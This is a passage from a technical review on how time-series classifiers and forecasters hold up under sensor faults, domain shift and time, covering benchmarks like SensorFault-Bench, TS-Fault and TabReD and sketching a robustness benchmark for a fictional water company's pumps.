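Unlabelled recordings are easy to collect, and adapting a model to them can help. Hoyez and colleagues simulated a chemical reaction and trained classifiers to recognise its temperature range. They then changed how strongly the reaction depended on temperature and gas velocity, a style shift. All four adaptation methods lost accuracy more slowly than a model without adaptation, but none prevented the loss. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because temperature is hard to infer from a reaction that barely responds to it. RAINCOAT, the best method for this shift, uses the frequencies in the signal. It lost its lead when the change was instead added noise, which affects all frequencies.

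Many of these methods make the new data resemble the old, which can go wrong if faults are more or less common at the new site. Suppose half of the training windows are faulty, but only 2% are at the new site. A method that forces the two sets to match exactly would have to make 48% of the new windows look faulty even though they are healthy. Regrouped classes are even harder to handle because the recordings do not change, so no method can detect the regrouping without labels.

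A new site may also have a fault that the old one never had. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) covers methods that must assign unfamiliar faults to an "unknown" class without access to the original data or labels for the new data. Most existing methods do this with a fixed threshold. Such thresholds have worked well for images, but according to the paper, nobody had established whether they also work for time series.

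Labels solve many of these problems if they arrive soon enough. Engineers can correct a soft sensor within days if they have daily laboratory results. Fault labels are much scarcer. Renault and colleagues supplied 500 labelled series at each of 100 steps in their experiments. The Porto compressor had three reported failures in six months, so its operators might wait two months for one new example after a change in its control settings.

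Which old data to keep depends on whether the change will last. If a plant retrains every month on the latest four weeks, its model may forget a start-up procedure that happens twice a year. But if the plant permanently changes its control settings, a model trained on older recordings may learn a relationship that no longer holds. The plant could keep both kinds of data and label each window with its regime and control version, so that the model can learn which relationship applies.

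In the drilling study, fine-tuning on labelled data from the new well improved the predictions further. But the labels come from a sensor near the drill bit, and with standard equipment the crew can read its detailed data only after drilling. The labels would be too late to help with that well, though they could help with the next one in the same field.

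## Does the model that wins on clean data also win under faults and over time?

Worse conditions can increase every model's error without changing the models' ranking, or they can change the ranking too. Suppose model A scores 95% on an archive and model B scores 90%. If they score 85% and 78% in a plant, the archive scores overstated how well both would perform there, but A was still the right choice. If they score 75% and 80% instead, B was the better choice for the plant.

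Most sensor-data studies that compare how models rank on clean data with how they rank under faults are about forecasting. The strongest evidence that the ranking usually stays the same comes from image data.

### When the order stays the same

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on familiar and on shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a line of the form

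Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. It stretches the scale near 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos of ten kinds of object | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
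| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from some camera locations | Photos from other locations | 0.88 for pretrained models, 0.54 for others |

The models ranged from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it. This is a good argument for benchmarks, because the best model on familiar data was nearly always the best on the shifted data too.

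Such a line also has a less obvious consequence for degradation. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, three models would perform as follows:

| Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.4% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 78.3% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 2.5 |

The models rank in the same order on clean and faulty data, but the best model has the highest relative degradation because its clean error is so small. A study can therefore find that accurate models are "less robust" in this sense even though the most accurate model is still the best choice.

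The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data did not hold for some shifts that resemble industrial ones. Two examples were random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photos and breast-tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data and used different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. A plant with different sensors could reasonably be compared to a new hospital or to a new camera location, where the relationship was weaker but did not disappear, so an engineer could not have known beforehand which case applied.

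### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains how models with the same test score can behave differently in use. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

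For example, a failing pump might always run hotter and vibrate more in the training data. One network could learn to rely on temperature and another on vibration, and both would score 97%. If the temperature sensor later drifts, only the network that relies on temperature will fail.

With an underspecified procedure, a model that uses the reliable signal scores as well on the clean test as one that doesn't, so identifying it takes an additional test. In the artificial dataset Spurious-Fourier, a model instead had to give up some training accuracy to predict correctly in the new domain.

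D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In some cases, the models differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. Goodarzi and colleagues may have found an industrial example of a related problem in a hydraulic test rig. Methods that did well on most tasks with random splits differed greatly on the rig's tasks when the conditions changed. However, that study compared different methods rather than repeated training runs of one method.

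These findings are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues. A line can fit models with accuracies from 20% to 95% very well and still be little help in choosing between two models at 95%, which is often the choice an engineer faces.

Later work limits both results. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy can become negative when the data are noisy and contain many nuisance features, which are inputs that do not help to identify the correct label. Industrial logs often have both problems. The Porto compressor's failure times are approximate, so some windows would get the wrong label, and some of its 20 variables are probably irrelevant to any given fault. It is unknown whether this is enough to reverse a ranking of fault classifiers.

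Random seeds may also matter less for sensor data than the examples of D'Amour and colleagues suggest. In the forecasting benchmark described next, retraining a model with a different seed usually changed its degradation only slightly.

### Eight sensor faults

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, introduce SensorFault-Bench, which adds artificial faults to real recordings. It has four forecasting tasks, all with hourly readings and 96 hours of history:

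- air pollution at a station in Beijing, six hours ahead
- the power output of a wind turbine, six hours ahead
- all seven channels of an electricity transformer, 96 hours ahead
- the occupancy of Californian freeways at 862 sensors, 96 hours ahead.

Each fault has a severity s between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when s = 1, with standard deviations measured on the training data:

| Fault | Effect at full severity |
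|---|---|
| Drift | Readings are off by 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Ups and downs shrink to a quarter of their size |
| Noise | Random errors have a standard deviation as large as the signal's |
| Spike | One reading is off by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Part of the window runs five times too slowly |
| Time compression | Part of the window runs ten times too fast, then repeats its last value |
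| Stuck sensor | The sensor shows the same value for the whole window |
| Missing data | Half of the window is missing in every channel |

Except for missing data, the faults affect only some of the channels, and the number rises with severity to at most half of them. For each test window, the benchmark draws a random severity, applies one fault to the history, and compares the forecast with the true future. The future itself stays unchanged, because a broken sensor does not change the actual weather or traffic. The degradation of a model under fault p is

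D_p = MSE under fault p / MSE on clean data,

where MSE is the mean squared error. The main score is the largest of the eight values, so a model cannot make up for failing badly under one fault by doing well under the others. Since the errors are squared, a D of 4 means that the root mean square error has doubled. The faulty coolant sensor discussed earlier, which raised the root mean square error from 3 to 5 °C, would have a D of 2.8.

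Drawing severities at random shows how early a model begins to fail. Suppose two models both have an MSE of 1 on clean data and 4 at full severity, so they would look equally robust if tested only at full severity. If one model's error follows 1 + 3s, where s is the severity from 0 to 1, its average over all severities is 2.5. If the other's follows 1 + 3s², its error rises more slowly at first and its average is 2.

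### Where the clean winner loses

The model with the lowest error on clean data also had the lowest error under its worst fault on only one of the four datasets, the Beijing air data. That model was GRU, a standard recurrent network.

On the wind turbine data, the convolutional network ModernTCN and the linear model DLinear were slightly more accurate than GRU when the data was clean, but GRU had the lowest degradation and the lowest error under faults. On the freeway data, the transformer PatchTST had the lowest clean error but the second-highest degradation, and ModernTCN had a lower error than PatchTST under faults. On the electrical transformer data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error, GRU had the lowest degradation, and DLinear had the lowest error under faults.

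Windmann and colleagues repeated the training twice with different seeds, and the winners remained the same. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the worst-fault degradation varied by no more than 0.118 between runs. Random variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain why the rankings disagree, although the disagreement was observed on only four datasets.

The error under the worst fault may come from a different fault for each model, such as noise for one and missing data for another. A plant whose main problem is lost messages would do better to compare the models' errors under missing data alone.

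How often faults occur also determines whether the clean winner is the wrong choice. Suppose model A has an MSE of 0.40 on clean data and 0.80 under faults, while B has 0.44 and 0.55. If faults are present for a share q of the time, the average errors are equal when

0.40 + 0.40q = 0.44 + 0.11q,

which gives q ≈ 14%. Below that share, A is better on average even though its degradation is much higher. A plant might still prefer B if a forecast during a fault could lead to a dangerous decision.

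Chronos-2, Amazon's foundation model, which Windmann and colleagues used without further training, did poorly on every dataset, either in clean error or in degradation. On the air data, its clean error was about the same as that of a naive forecast that repeats the last reading, and on the turbine data it was higher than the naive forecast's. Its degradation on these two datasets was the second lowest, but that matters little because the model was so inaccurate even on clean data. On the other two datasets, its degradation was the highest of all the models.

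The type of fault that did the most damage also depended on the task. Noise and other errors in the values did the most harm on the air and turbine data, while stuck sensors and missing data did the most on the transformer and freeway data. Because the tasks differ in several ways, Windmann and colleagues varied these differences separately on the transformer. At the longer forecast range, all seven models were hurt most by stuck or missing readings when they predicted all seven channels, but by wrong values when they predicted only the oil temperature. A fault test for one target may therefore be misleading for another target on the same machine.

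### Why no remedy worked everywhere

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven methods for making forecasts more robust. Each helped with some faults or datasets, but none reduced degradation everywhere.

Adversarial training teaches a model to tolerate small input changes chosen to increase its error as much as possible. It reduced degradation on the air and turbine data, where noise did the most damage, but increased it on the freeway data, where missing and stuck readings did more. A plausible explanation is that learning to tolerate small errors in every reading doesn't prepare a model for losing half of the readings.

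Training on seven types of fault that were related but not identical to the test faults had the opposite pattern. It consistently reduced degradation on the freeway data, but on the air and turbine data it helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) can improve a model's benchmark score while making the model less robust. It rescales each input window using its mean and standard deviation, then reverses the rescaling on the forecast. On the freeway data, RevIN lowered the clean MSE by 0.063 on average but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071. Averaged over the models, it increased degradation on every dataset and with every seed. This is probably because a faulty sensor distorts the mean and standard deviation, which spreads the error to the whole forecast.

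Averaging several models was the most consistent way to reduce errors. But all the models receive the same faulty reading, so averaging is unlikely to remove an error they share.

### Faults that look like a new regime

*TS-Fault* compares more models than SensorFault-Bench and reaches a more dramatic conclusion. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets about energy, electricity use and weather. They placed the faults in the parts of the history that matter most for the forecast. They then compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

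| Fault | Median rise in error | Correlation with clean ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A brief disturbance that appears at the wrong time | 3.7% | 0.93 |
| Related channels stop moving together | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| The series seems to enter a new regime, with gaps around the change | about 18,000% | 0.03 |
| A sensor fault spreads to other channels | about 1,400% | 0.06 |

The ranking on clean data stayed almost the same under the first two faults, which seems to contradict the results of SensorFault-Bench. But those faults barely raised the errors, so the order was unlikely to change much. The 21 models also range from a naive forecast to modern transformers, and in such a varied group the correlation can stay high even if the best few models change places.

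Zhao and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.54 between clean accuracy and robustness, and conclude that choosing the model with the best clean score can be worse than choosing at random. They measure robustness by degradation, which tends to be higher for models with a small clean error, as in the example with three accuracies. Ranking the 21 models by their average error under faults instead, using the published results, gives a correlation of about 0.05 with the clean ranking. The clean ranking was therefore useless for predicting which models would do best under these faults, but it did not systematically favor the worse ones.

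In the regime change that *TS-Fault* simulates, the history shifts to a new level but the true future continues at the old one, so a model that follows the change gets a large error. This is a fair test for a sensor that wrongly reports a new regime, but it would penalise models that adapt quickly to a real change. For example, if an operator raises the pressure from 6 to 8 bar shortly before the forecast, 8 bar is a sensible forecast, but this test would score it against a true value of 6 bar.

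Under the fault, the average error of two recurrent networks, GRU and LSTM, rose by only 14% and 7%, while that of most other models rose more than a hundredfold. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks smooth out the fault. Another reason may be that their internal state stays between −1 and 1, so an extreme input can't produce an equally extreme forecast. This limit helps when the reading is false, but it could also make the networks slow to follow a process that has really moved to a new level.

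The three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the highest average errors under faults, even higher than the naive forecast. TimesFM had ranked second on clean data. SensorFault-Bench used different faults and a newer version of Chronos, so the two studies are moderate evidence that foundation models are fragile when not adapted to the data. In both studies, GRU was also more robust than expected from its accuracy on clean data.

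### Do the leaders keep their lead?

A ranking can also change without any sensor fault, because the data change over time. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a forecasting benchmark in which models predict values that do not exist yet, so they cannot have seen the answers in training. The benchmark collects public data such as river levels, air pollution, bitcoin prices and visits to Wikipedia, and scores the forecasts when the true values arrive.

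Its main results cover ten datasets in June 2026. They include accuracy and stability, which is the standard deviation of a model's error across data releases. The table shows average ranks for some of the 12 methods, where lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates a model's full predicted distribution rather than a single predicted value.

| Model | Root mean square error | CRPS | Stability |
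|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| TiRex | 4.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Toto 1.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 | 10.5 |

Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM rank highest on three conventional benchmarks that use CRPS. On the live data, they still had the lowest root mean square errors but ranked in the middle or lower on CRPS and stability. Wen and colleagues conclude that these models perform poorly on changing data.

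The detailed results suggest another explanation, which is that the models were not all tested on the same data. On temperatures at San Francisco airport, the stability score of these three models was about 27. The four simple baselines, such as a moving average, scored about 26, while the other five foundation models scored between 0.7 and 3.9. Seven such different methods are unlikely to be almost equally unstable unless they were all tested on the same few very difficult releases. The other five models probably missed those releases, possibly because the benchmark scores each model only on data released after it joined.

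The CRPS results fall into the same two groups. On bitcoin prices, the three leaders and most of the other foundation models had typical errors of about 1%, but the leaders' CRPS was roughly ten times as high. In four weekly rankings of all 12 methods, starting at the end of June, the lead on CRPS passed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and TabPFN-TS. Three of these four lead the conventional benchmarks.

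So the reversal in June is weak evidence that conventional benchmarks rank the wrong models highest. The weekly results suggest only that the best model changes from week to week among several similarly good ones. Even if the reversal is real, one month of data cannot show how equipment wear or the seasons affect a model's performance, and none of the ten datasets comes from a factory.

A model can be stable and still inaccurate. One whose error is always 10 is perfectly stable, but it is far less useful than a less stable model whose error alternates between 1 and 3.

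### Splitting business data by time

For tables of data, there is a more direct test of whether time affects a ranking. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025), in *TabReD*, collected eight datasets from business applications, with tasks such as predicting delivery times, house prices and loan defaults. They trained and tested the same methods with a random split and with a time-wise split, keeping the training and test sets the same size. They also repeated the time-wise test with only the 20 most important input variables. The table shows the average improvement over a simple neural network:

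| Method | Random split | Time-wise split | Time-wise split, 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Several networks with a richer encoding of numbers | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| TabR | 0.6% | −2.8% | 1.1% |

In a comparison of six methods, XGBoost lost first place and TabR fell from third to last when the test data came later than the training data. TabR predicts by looking up similar training examples. With a random split, these can come from the same week as the test case, but with a time-wise split, they are all older.

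Time is not the only reason for TabR's fall, though, because with 20 variables it was the best of the six despite the time-wise split. With hundreds of variables, irrelevant ones may make it hard to judge which examples are similar. TabR also came second on the weather dataset with the time-wise split, and that dataset is probably the closest of the eight to sensor data.

Rubachev and colleagues also examined 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks and found leakage in 11. Of the datasets without such problems, 53 may have changed over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to check. Similarly, the files of many datasets in the UCR archive do not record when or where each series was made.

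### Foundation models in factories

Tests on manufacturing data give a mixed picture of foundation models. Calisir and Leszek, in *A comparison of open time-series foundation models for industrial manufacturing applications*, used them to forecast the energy use of a steel plant and the electric current in the spindle of a milling machine. These are the mean absolute errors:

| Model and input | Steel plant | Milling machine |
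|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 without training, past values only | 11.31 | 4.98 |
| Chronos-2 after fine-tuning, past values only | 10.03 | 4.85 |
| Chronos-2 after fine-tuning, with known future inputs | 10.34 | 4.09 |
| CatBoost, with known future inputs | 10.50 | 2.93 |

For the steel plant, the only inputs known in advance are the time of day and the day of the week. Energy use follows a regular pattern, and Chronos-2 predicted it well from past values alone. CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, was nearly as accurate using only the time and day.

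On the milling machine, Chronos-2 with past values alone was no better than always predicting the average current. The current depends on what the machine is about to do, which the control program determines. Given the planned speeds and accelerations, CatBoost was much more accurate than Chronos-2. It used only the planned values for each moment and no past readings of the current, so its task was extrinsic regression, which makes the result unusually relevant to soft sensors.

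The milling data come from only 18 experiments. Calisir and Leszek ensured that the training and test sets both covered all the machine's settings, so the comparison does not show which model would do best with new settings. They also removed the periods when the machine was idle, and they leave noise, missing data and irregular sampling to future work.

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, also report that a small specialised model can beat a large general one. They forecast two years of daily electricity use in one home. SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, had a mean absolute error of 4.28 after training on this home's data, compared with 4.49 for the 500-million-parameter TimesFM after fine-tuning. But another foundation model, TiRex, had an error of 3.78 without fine-tuning, using the same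 lengths of history and forecast. The paper does not state whether the test days were the same, but if they were, the best foundation model was more accurate than SAMFormer.

### What carries over to classification?

The closest counterpart to SensorFault-Bench for classifying industrial time series is a 2023 study by Marcel Dix and colleagues. Windmann and colleagues, including Dix, describe it as a test in which data quality gradually gets worse. The study separately measures clean performance, degradation, and performance under stress, but it does not compare methods for improving robustness.

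Classifier rankings also changed in some results from earlier sections but not in others. Padding the UCR series changed the ranking considerably, while ROCKET stayed in first place on irregular data. In the experiment with gaps in 64 UCR datasets, MiniRocket was usually the best of three classifiers with either kind of data loss. Always choosing it would have worked well, though less reliably when the losses were clustered.

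The sizes of the forecasting effects do not carry over to classification, because a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%. If a classifier has 5% error on clean data, its error can rise at most 20-fold, whereas a forecast's error has no upper limit and can rise several hundredfold. Extrinsic regression is more like forecasting, because its errors are also unbounded.

The same fault may also affect forecasting and classification differently. A forecast often depends heavily on the latest readings, so a sensor that gets stuck just before the forecast does a lot of harm. A classifier may need only a short event somewhere in the window, so a stuck reading at the end might not affect it. But a fault that hides this event, such as clustered losses, can harm a classifier more than a forecast.

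The ways rankings go wrong seem more general. RevIN rescales its input much as many classifiers rescale each series, so a faulty reading could distort the classifiers' inputs in the same way. TabR's difficulties with older examples could also affect nearest-neighbour classifiers. *TabReD*'s results apply most directly to methods that summarise a series as features for a tabular model, as some of the best regressors on the public archive do. But its datasets describe customers, houses and journeys, so they are weak evidence about how quickly a machine's sensor data change.

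### Injected and real faults

Injecting faults into a recording lets researchers compare a model's error on the same data with and without the fault, so any rise in error must come from the fault. With real faults, the clean readings are usually lost, and the machine may have been behaving unusually at the same time.

Injected faults also tend to leave out that connection between the sensor and the machine, such as when a temperature sensor cuts out because a bearing overheats. SensorFault-Bench injects its faults without regard to such causes. *TS-Fault* is more realistic because it makes some gaps more likely when the signal is changing rapidly, but the strength of that connection is still a design choice.

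In some classification tasks, the goal is to detect the sensor fault itself. If "sensor stuck" is one of the labels, freezing a healthy recording changes its correct label. A benchmark that kept the old label would count a correct prediction as an error.

Real faults also occur together. A network failure can remove some readings, delay others and leave the rest at their last value. SensorFault-Bench applies one fault at a time, and a model that handles each separately may not handle all three at once. The "clean" recordings can also contain undetected faults, in which case the measured degradation is the effect of adding a fault to data that was already faulty.

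Finally, the ranking depends on how severe the injected faults are. Windmann and colleagues set the maximum severities to allow comparison between datasets and did not estimate them from how often such faults occur. A drift of 0.75 standard deviations could be routine for a cheap gas sensor and almost impossible for a calibrated thermometer. They therefore recommend using the benchmark to find weaknesses and then testing the remaining models on faults recorded in the plant. They also suggest field studies that rank the same models under simulated and recorded faults. If the two rankings agreed across several plants, engineers could rely on injected faults for much of the selection and save their few real fault recordings for a final check.

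## What should a benchmark for robustness contain?

None of the benchmarks described so far combines tests of classifiers or regression models on new machines, later periods, unfamiliar operating regimes and sensor faults, but researchers have tried most of these tests separately. This section uses a fictional water company to show how the tests could fit together. The company has 40 pumps, ten at each of four sites, and has logged their pressure, flow, speed, motor current, temperature and vibration for two years. All the results for these pumps are also fictional.

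### Intended use

Windmann and colleagues designed the Industrial AI Robustness Card, a template for documenting how well a model copes with difficult conditions. It includes the model's intended use and its operational design domain, which is the range of machines, sites, operating modes and sensor values the model should handle.

The company might write: "Every hour, the model uses the last hour of readings to decide whether a pump has a developing fault that needs repair within two weeks. It must work on new pumps from their first day, including at new sites, for a year without retraining."

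This statement determines much of the test. "From their first day" means that the model can't train on any data from the test pumps, and "for a year" sets the length of the test period. If the company only wanted to monitor the pumps it already has, a test on new pumps would be unnecessarily hard. The card's protocol also recommends setting acceptance thresholds in advance, such as one false alarm per pump every five months. Otherwise, people may be tempted to adjust the thresholds after seeing the results.

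### The original log

The benchmark should include the raw sensor log, with its gaps and frozen values and the measurement and arrival times of each reading. It should also include the commands that the controller sent to each pump.

Recent forecasting benchmarks remove much of this. QUITOBENCH (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic data from applications at the payment company Alipay and keeps only the highest value in each ten-minute or one-hour interval. This preserves peaks, but an interval with one spike looks the same as one with ten. TIME (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) accepts only regularly sampled series. It moves misaligned timestamps to the nearest standard time and replaces extreme outliers with the previous valid reading. It also flags series that consist mostly of a few repeated values, so readings from a stuck pressure sensor might never reach the test. Such cleaning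 makes sense for comparing forecasts, since nobody can forecast a logging error, but it would remove much of what the pump benchmark is meant to test.

Many methods cannot use a raw log, so the company should also publish a cleaned version and the code that produced it. The code should use only past readings, as a live system would have to.

### Four test cells

The benchmark divides the pumps into 20 known and 20 new ones, and the log into a first and a second year. Models train only on the known pumps in the first year. One week of each month is reserved for testing, with a one-day gap on each side so that neighbouring windows are not split between the training and test sets. If a fault develops over several weeks, all of its windows go into the same set.

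Crossing the two divisions gives four test cells. These might be the results for one model, where the error is the average of its error rates on healthy and faulty windows:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Known pumps | 4% | 6% |
| New pumps | 12% | 20% |

The 4% error is the closest equivalent of an archive score. Time alone adds 2 percentage points, and new pumps alone add 8. If these effects were additive, the error on new pumps in the second year would be 14%. It is 20%, so the combination adds another 6 points, which a benchmark without the fourth cell would miss. Both years contain every season, so the difference between the columns comes mainly from wear and changes in equipment or operation.

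*A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) describes the same approach for measurements made at many places over time. Researchers can leave out periods, locations, or both.

The new pumps might happen to be harder to classify than the known ones. The organisers should check this by repeating the experiment with different pumps in each group.

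### A new site and a new regime

Ten of the new pumps make up a site that is absent from the training data, and the other ten stand next to known pumps at the three remaining sites. In the first year, the model might have an error of 9% on new pumps at familiar sites and 15% at the new site, which averages to the 12% in the table. The company could then expect larger errors when it opens a site than when it adds a pump to an existing one.

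One held-out site is too little evidence for a claim about new sites, because that site may be unusual. The organisers should therefore hold out each of the four sites in turn. Even then, the claim rests on four results. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a guide aimed mainly at biomedical research, warn that estimates from leaving out one site at a time are very uncertain when there are few sites.

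An operating regime can be held out in a similar way. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) does this at two levels of difficulty. Its moderate test leaves intermediate operating conditions out of training, so the model has data from both sides of the gap. Its severe test leaves out the highest conditions, so the model has to extrapolate. For the pumps, the moderate test could leave out speeds between 60% and 75% of the maximum, and the severe test all speeds above 90%. Both tests should use known pumps in the first year, so that only the regime is new.

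That study also shows that a good test can have an unreliable baseline. It cuts continuous recordings into 100-millisecond windows and shuffles them before splitting them into training and test sets, assuming that the windows are approximately independent. If they are not, the score under familiar conditions is too high and the drop under new conditions looks larger than it is.

For a milder shift, the training and test data can overlap. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, assign each case to the training side with probability

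1 / (1 + exp(1.5z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a chosen variable lies above its average. If that variable is pump speed, a window one standard deviation above average has an 18% chance of going into training, and a window one standard deviation below has an 82% chance. The training data then contain mostly slow running and the test data mostly fast running.

These tests need no new recordings. *ControlledShifts* (2026) creates its trajectory-prediction benchmarks entirely by dividing existing data in new ways. One function describes each case, and another uses that description to determine whether the case is available for training. Because all the benchmarks share the same underlying data, recording quality does not differ between them.

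### Faults of known severity

The split tests only include sensor faults that happened to occur, so the benchmark should also inject faults into healthy recordings. Deciding which faults are realistic is the hard part. A project at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a useful model for this.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while a network classifies the signals from two radiation monitors. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, based their disturbances on measured noise and on what operators would consider plausible. Both monitors respond to the same particle beam, so the disturbance of channel c at time t has a shared part and a smaller independent part:

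δ(t, c) = 0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c),

where u and v can take any value between −1 and 1, and the result is in standard deviations of the channel. A program then searched for values of u and v that would change the network's label. The table shows the share of test windows on which the network withstood this search, before and after further training on disturbed examples:

| Size of disturbance | Original network | After further training |
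|---|---|---|
| Half | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| As measured | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Double | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on undisturbed windows was about 94% in both cases. Testing only the smallest disturbance would have hidden how quickly the network fails when the noise is twice as large as expected.

A badly specified test can be worse than none. When Fink and colleagues disturbed the data after rescaling, used a single limit for all channels and ignored padding, the network seemed to withstand the search on only 9.5% of windows. Most of the disturbances the search found could not occur in the real system. Discarding those raised the figure to 76.7%.

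In one recording, they also found a disturbance that changed the labels of a whole run of successive windows.

For the pumps, technicians could list the faults they know and use calibration records to choose the severities. If most pressure sensors drift by less than 0.2 bar a year and the worst by 0.8 bar, the benchmark could test drifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 bar. For lost readings, the benchmark should keep the loss rate at 10% and vary the average burst length, for example from 2 to 10 to 100 readings. In the Gilbert–Elliott model, bursts averaging 100 readings require r = 0.01 and p ≈ 0.0011.

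Combined faults quickly become too numerous to test in full. Eight types of fault form 28 pairs, and testing each fault in a pair at four severities makes 28 × 4 × 4 = 448 conditions. The company could limit the test to combinations that appear in its maintenance records.

### Checking the faults against real ones

Injected faults can differ from real ones in ways the organisers did not anticipate. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) injected ten types of anomaly into readings from 12 electricity meters. Missing readings were trivial to detect and spikes fairly easy, but stuck values and delayed responses were hard for every model. The average score therefore depends on the mix of anomalies, and they caution that it cannot establish whether a model would detect real faults in a building.

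If the pump company's technicians have recorded, say, 30 episodes of sensor failure, the company can compare a model's errors during those episodes with its errors under injected faults. Suppose a simulated stuck sensor raises the error from 4% to 7%, but real stuck sensors raise it to 15%. The simulation must be missing something, perhaps that these sensors tend to stick when the pump is already vibrating heavily. If the models also rank differently on real and injected faults, the company should not choose a model by its score on the injected ones.

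### Choosing a model without seeing the test

Most methods have settings to choose before the final test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three ways of choosing them when the test data come from a new domain:

- Hold back some data from every training domain and pool them for validation.
- Leave out one whole training domain at a time, and average the scores on the domains left out.
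- Use labelled data from the test domain, known as an oracle.

The oracle uses information that the company would not have before it opens a new site. Its results can show what a method is capable of, as with the artificial frequency dataset in *WOODS*, but a leaderboard should list them separately.

Validation that leaves out whole sites may not choose better settings than pooled validation, even though it resembles the real situation most closely. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, found no reliable gain in image classification. The 16 settings out of 64 that did best in pooled validation were ranked by their average score on left-out domains minus the standard deviation, and the highest-ranked setting was chosen. Zaveri developed this rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others. Across the 14 test domains in those two, the rule did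 better than pooled validation in five and worse in nine. The average difference was +0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. In an earlier experiment with product reviews, a similar rule did 0.3 points worse and needed three times as many training runs.

Lawal and colleagues found that, in engineering data, tuning gains on the training side predicted gains on familiar data and under the mild shift, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with gains under the severe shift.

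Pooled validation is therefore a reasonable default for the pumps. Zaveri held back individual examples, but windows from one pump are too similar for that, so the company should hold back whole pumps. It should train on 15 of the 20 known pumps, choose the settings on the other five, and then retrain on all 20. It should also fix the number of settings that each method may try, and keep the test labels on its own server. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, because settings are harder to fit to many domains than to one, and the company can do this by testing on each of the four sites in turn.

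### Why 10,000 windows may be worth only 66

Suppose the test set contains 500 windows from each of the 20 new pumps, 10,000 in total, and a model classifies 90% of them correctly. If the windows were independent, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points. But a model that mistakes one pump's normal hum for a fault will probably repeat the error every hour.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in the results that comes from differences between pumps. For N windows in groups of m, the effective sample size is

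N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

With a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.3 = 150.7, and the effective sample size is about 66. The 10,000 windows are as informative as 66 windows from 66 different pumps. The standard error is then 3.7 points, so a lead of two points over another model may be due to chance.

Collecting more windows from the same pumps hardly helps:

| Test set | Windows | Effective sample size |
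|---|---|---|
| 20 pumps, 50 windows each | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 pumps, 500 windows each | 10,000 | 66 |
| 20 pumps, 5,000 windows each | 100,000 | 67 |
| 40 pumps, 50 windows each | 2,000 | 127 |

Baygin and colleagues count even more strictly, treating 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units when the claim is about new people. The formula also gives 30 if ρ is 1.

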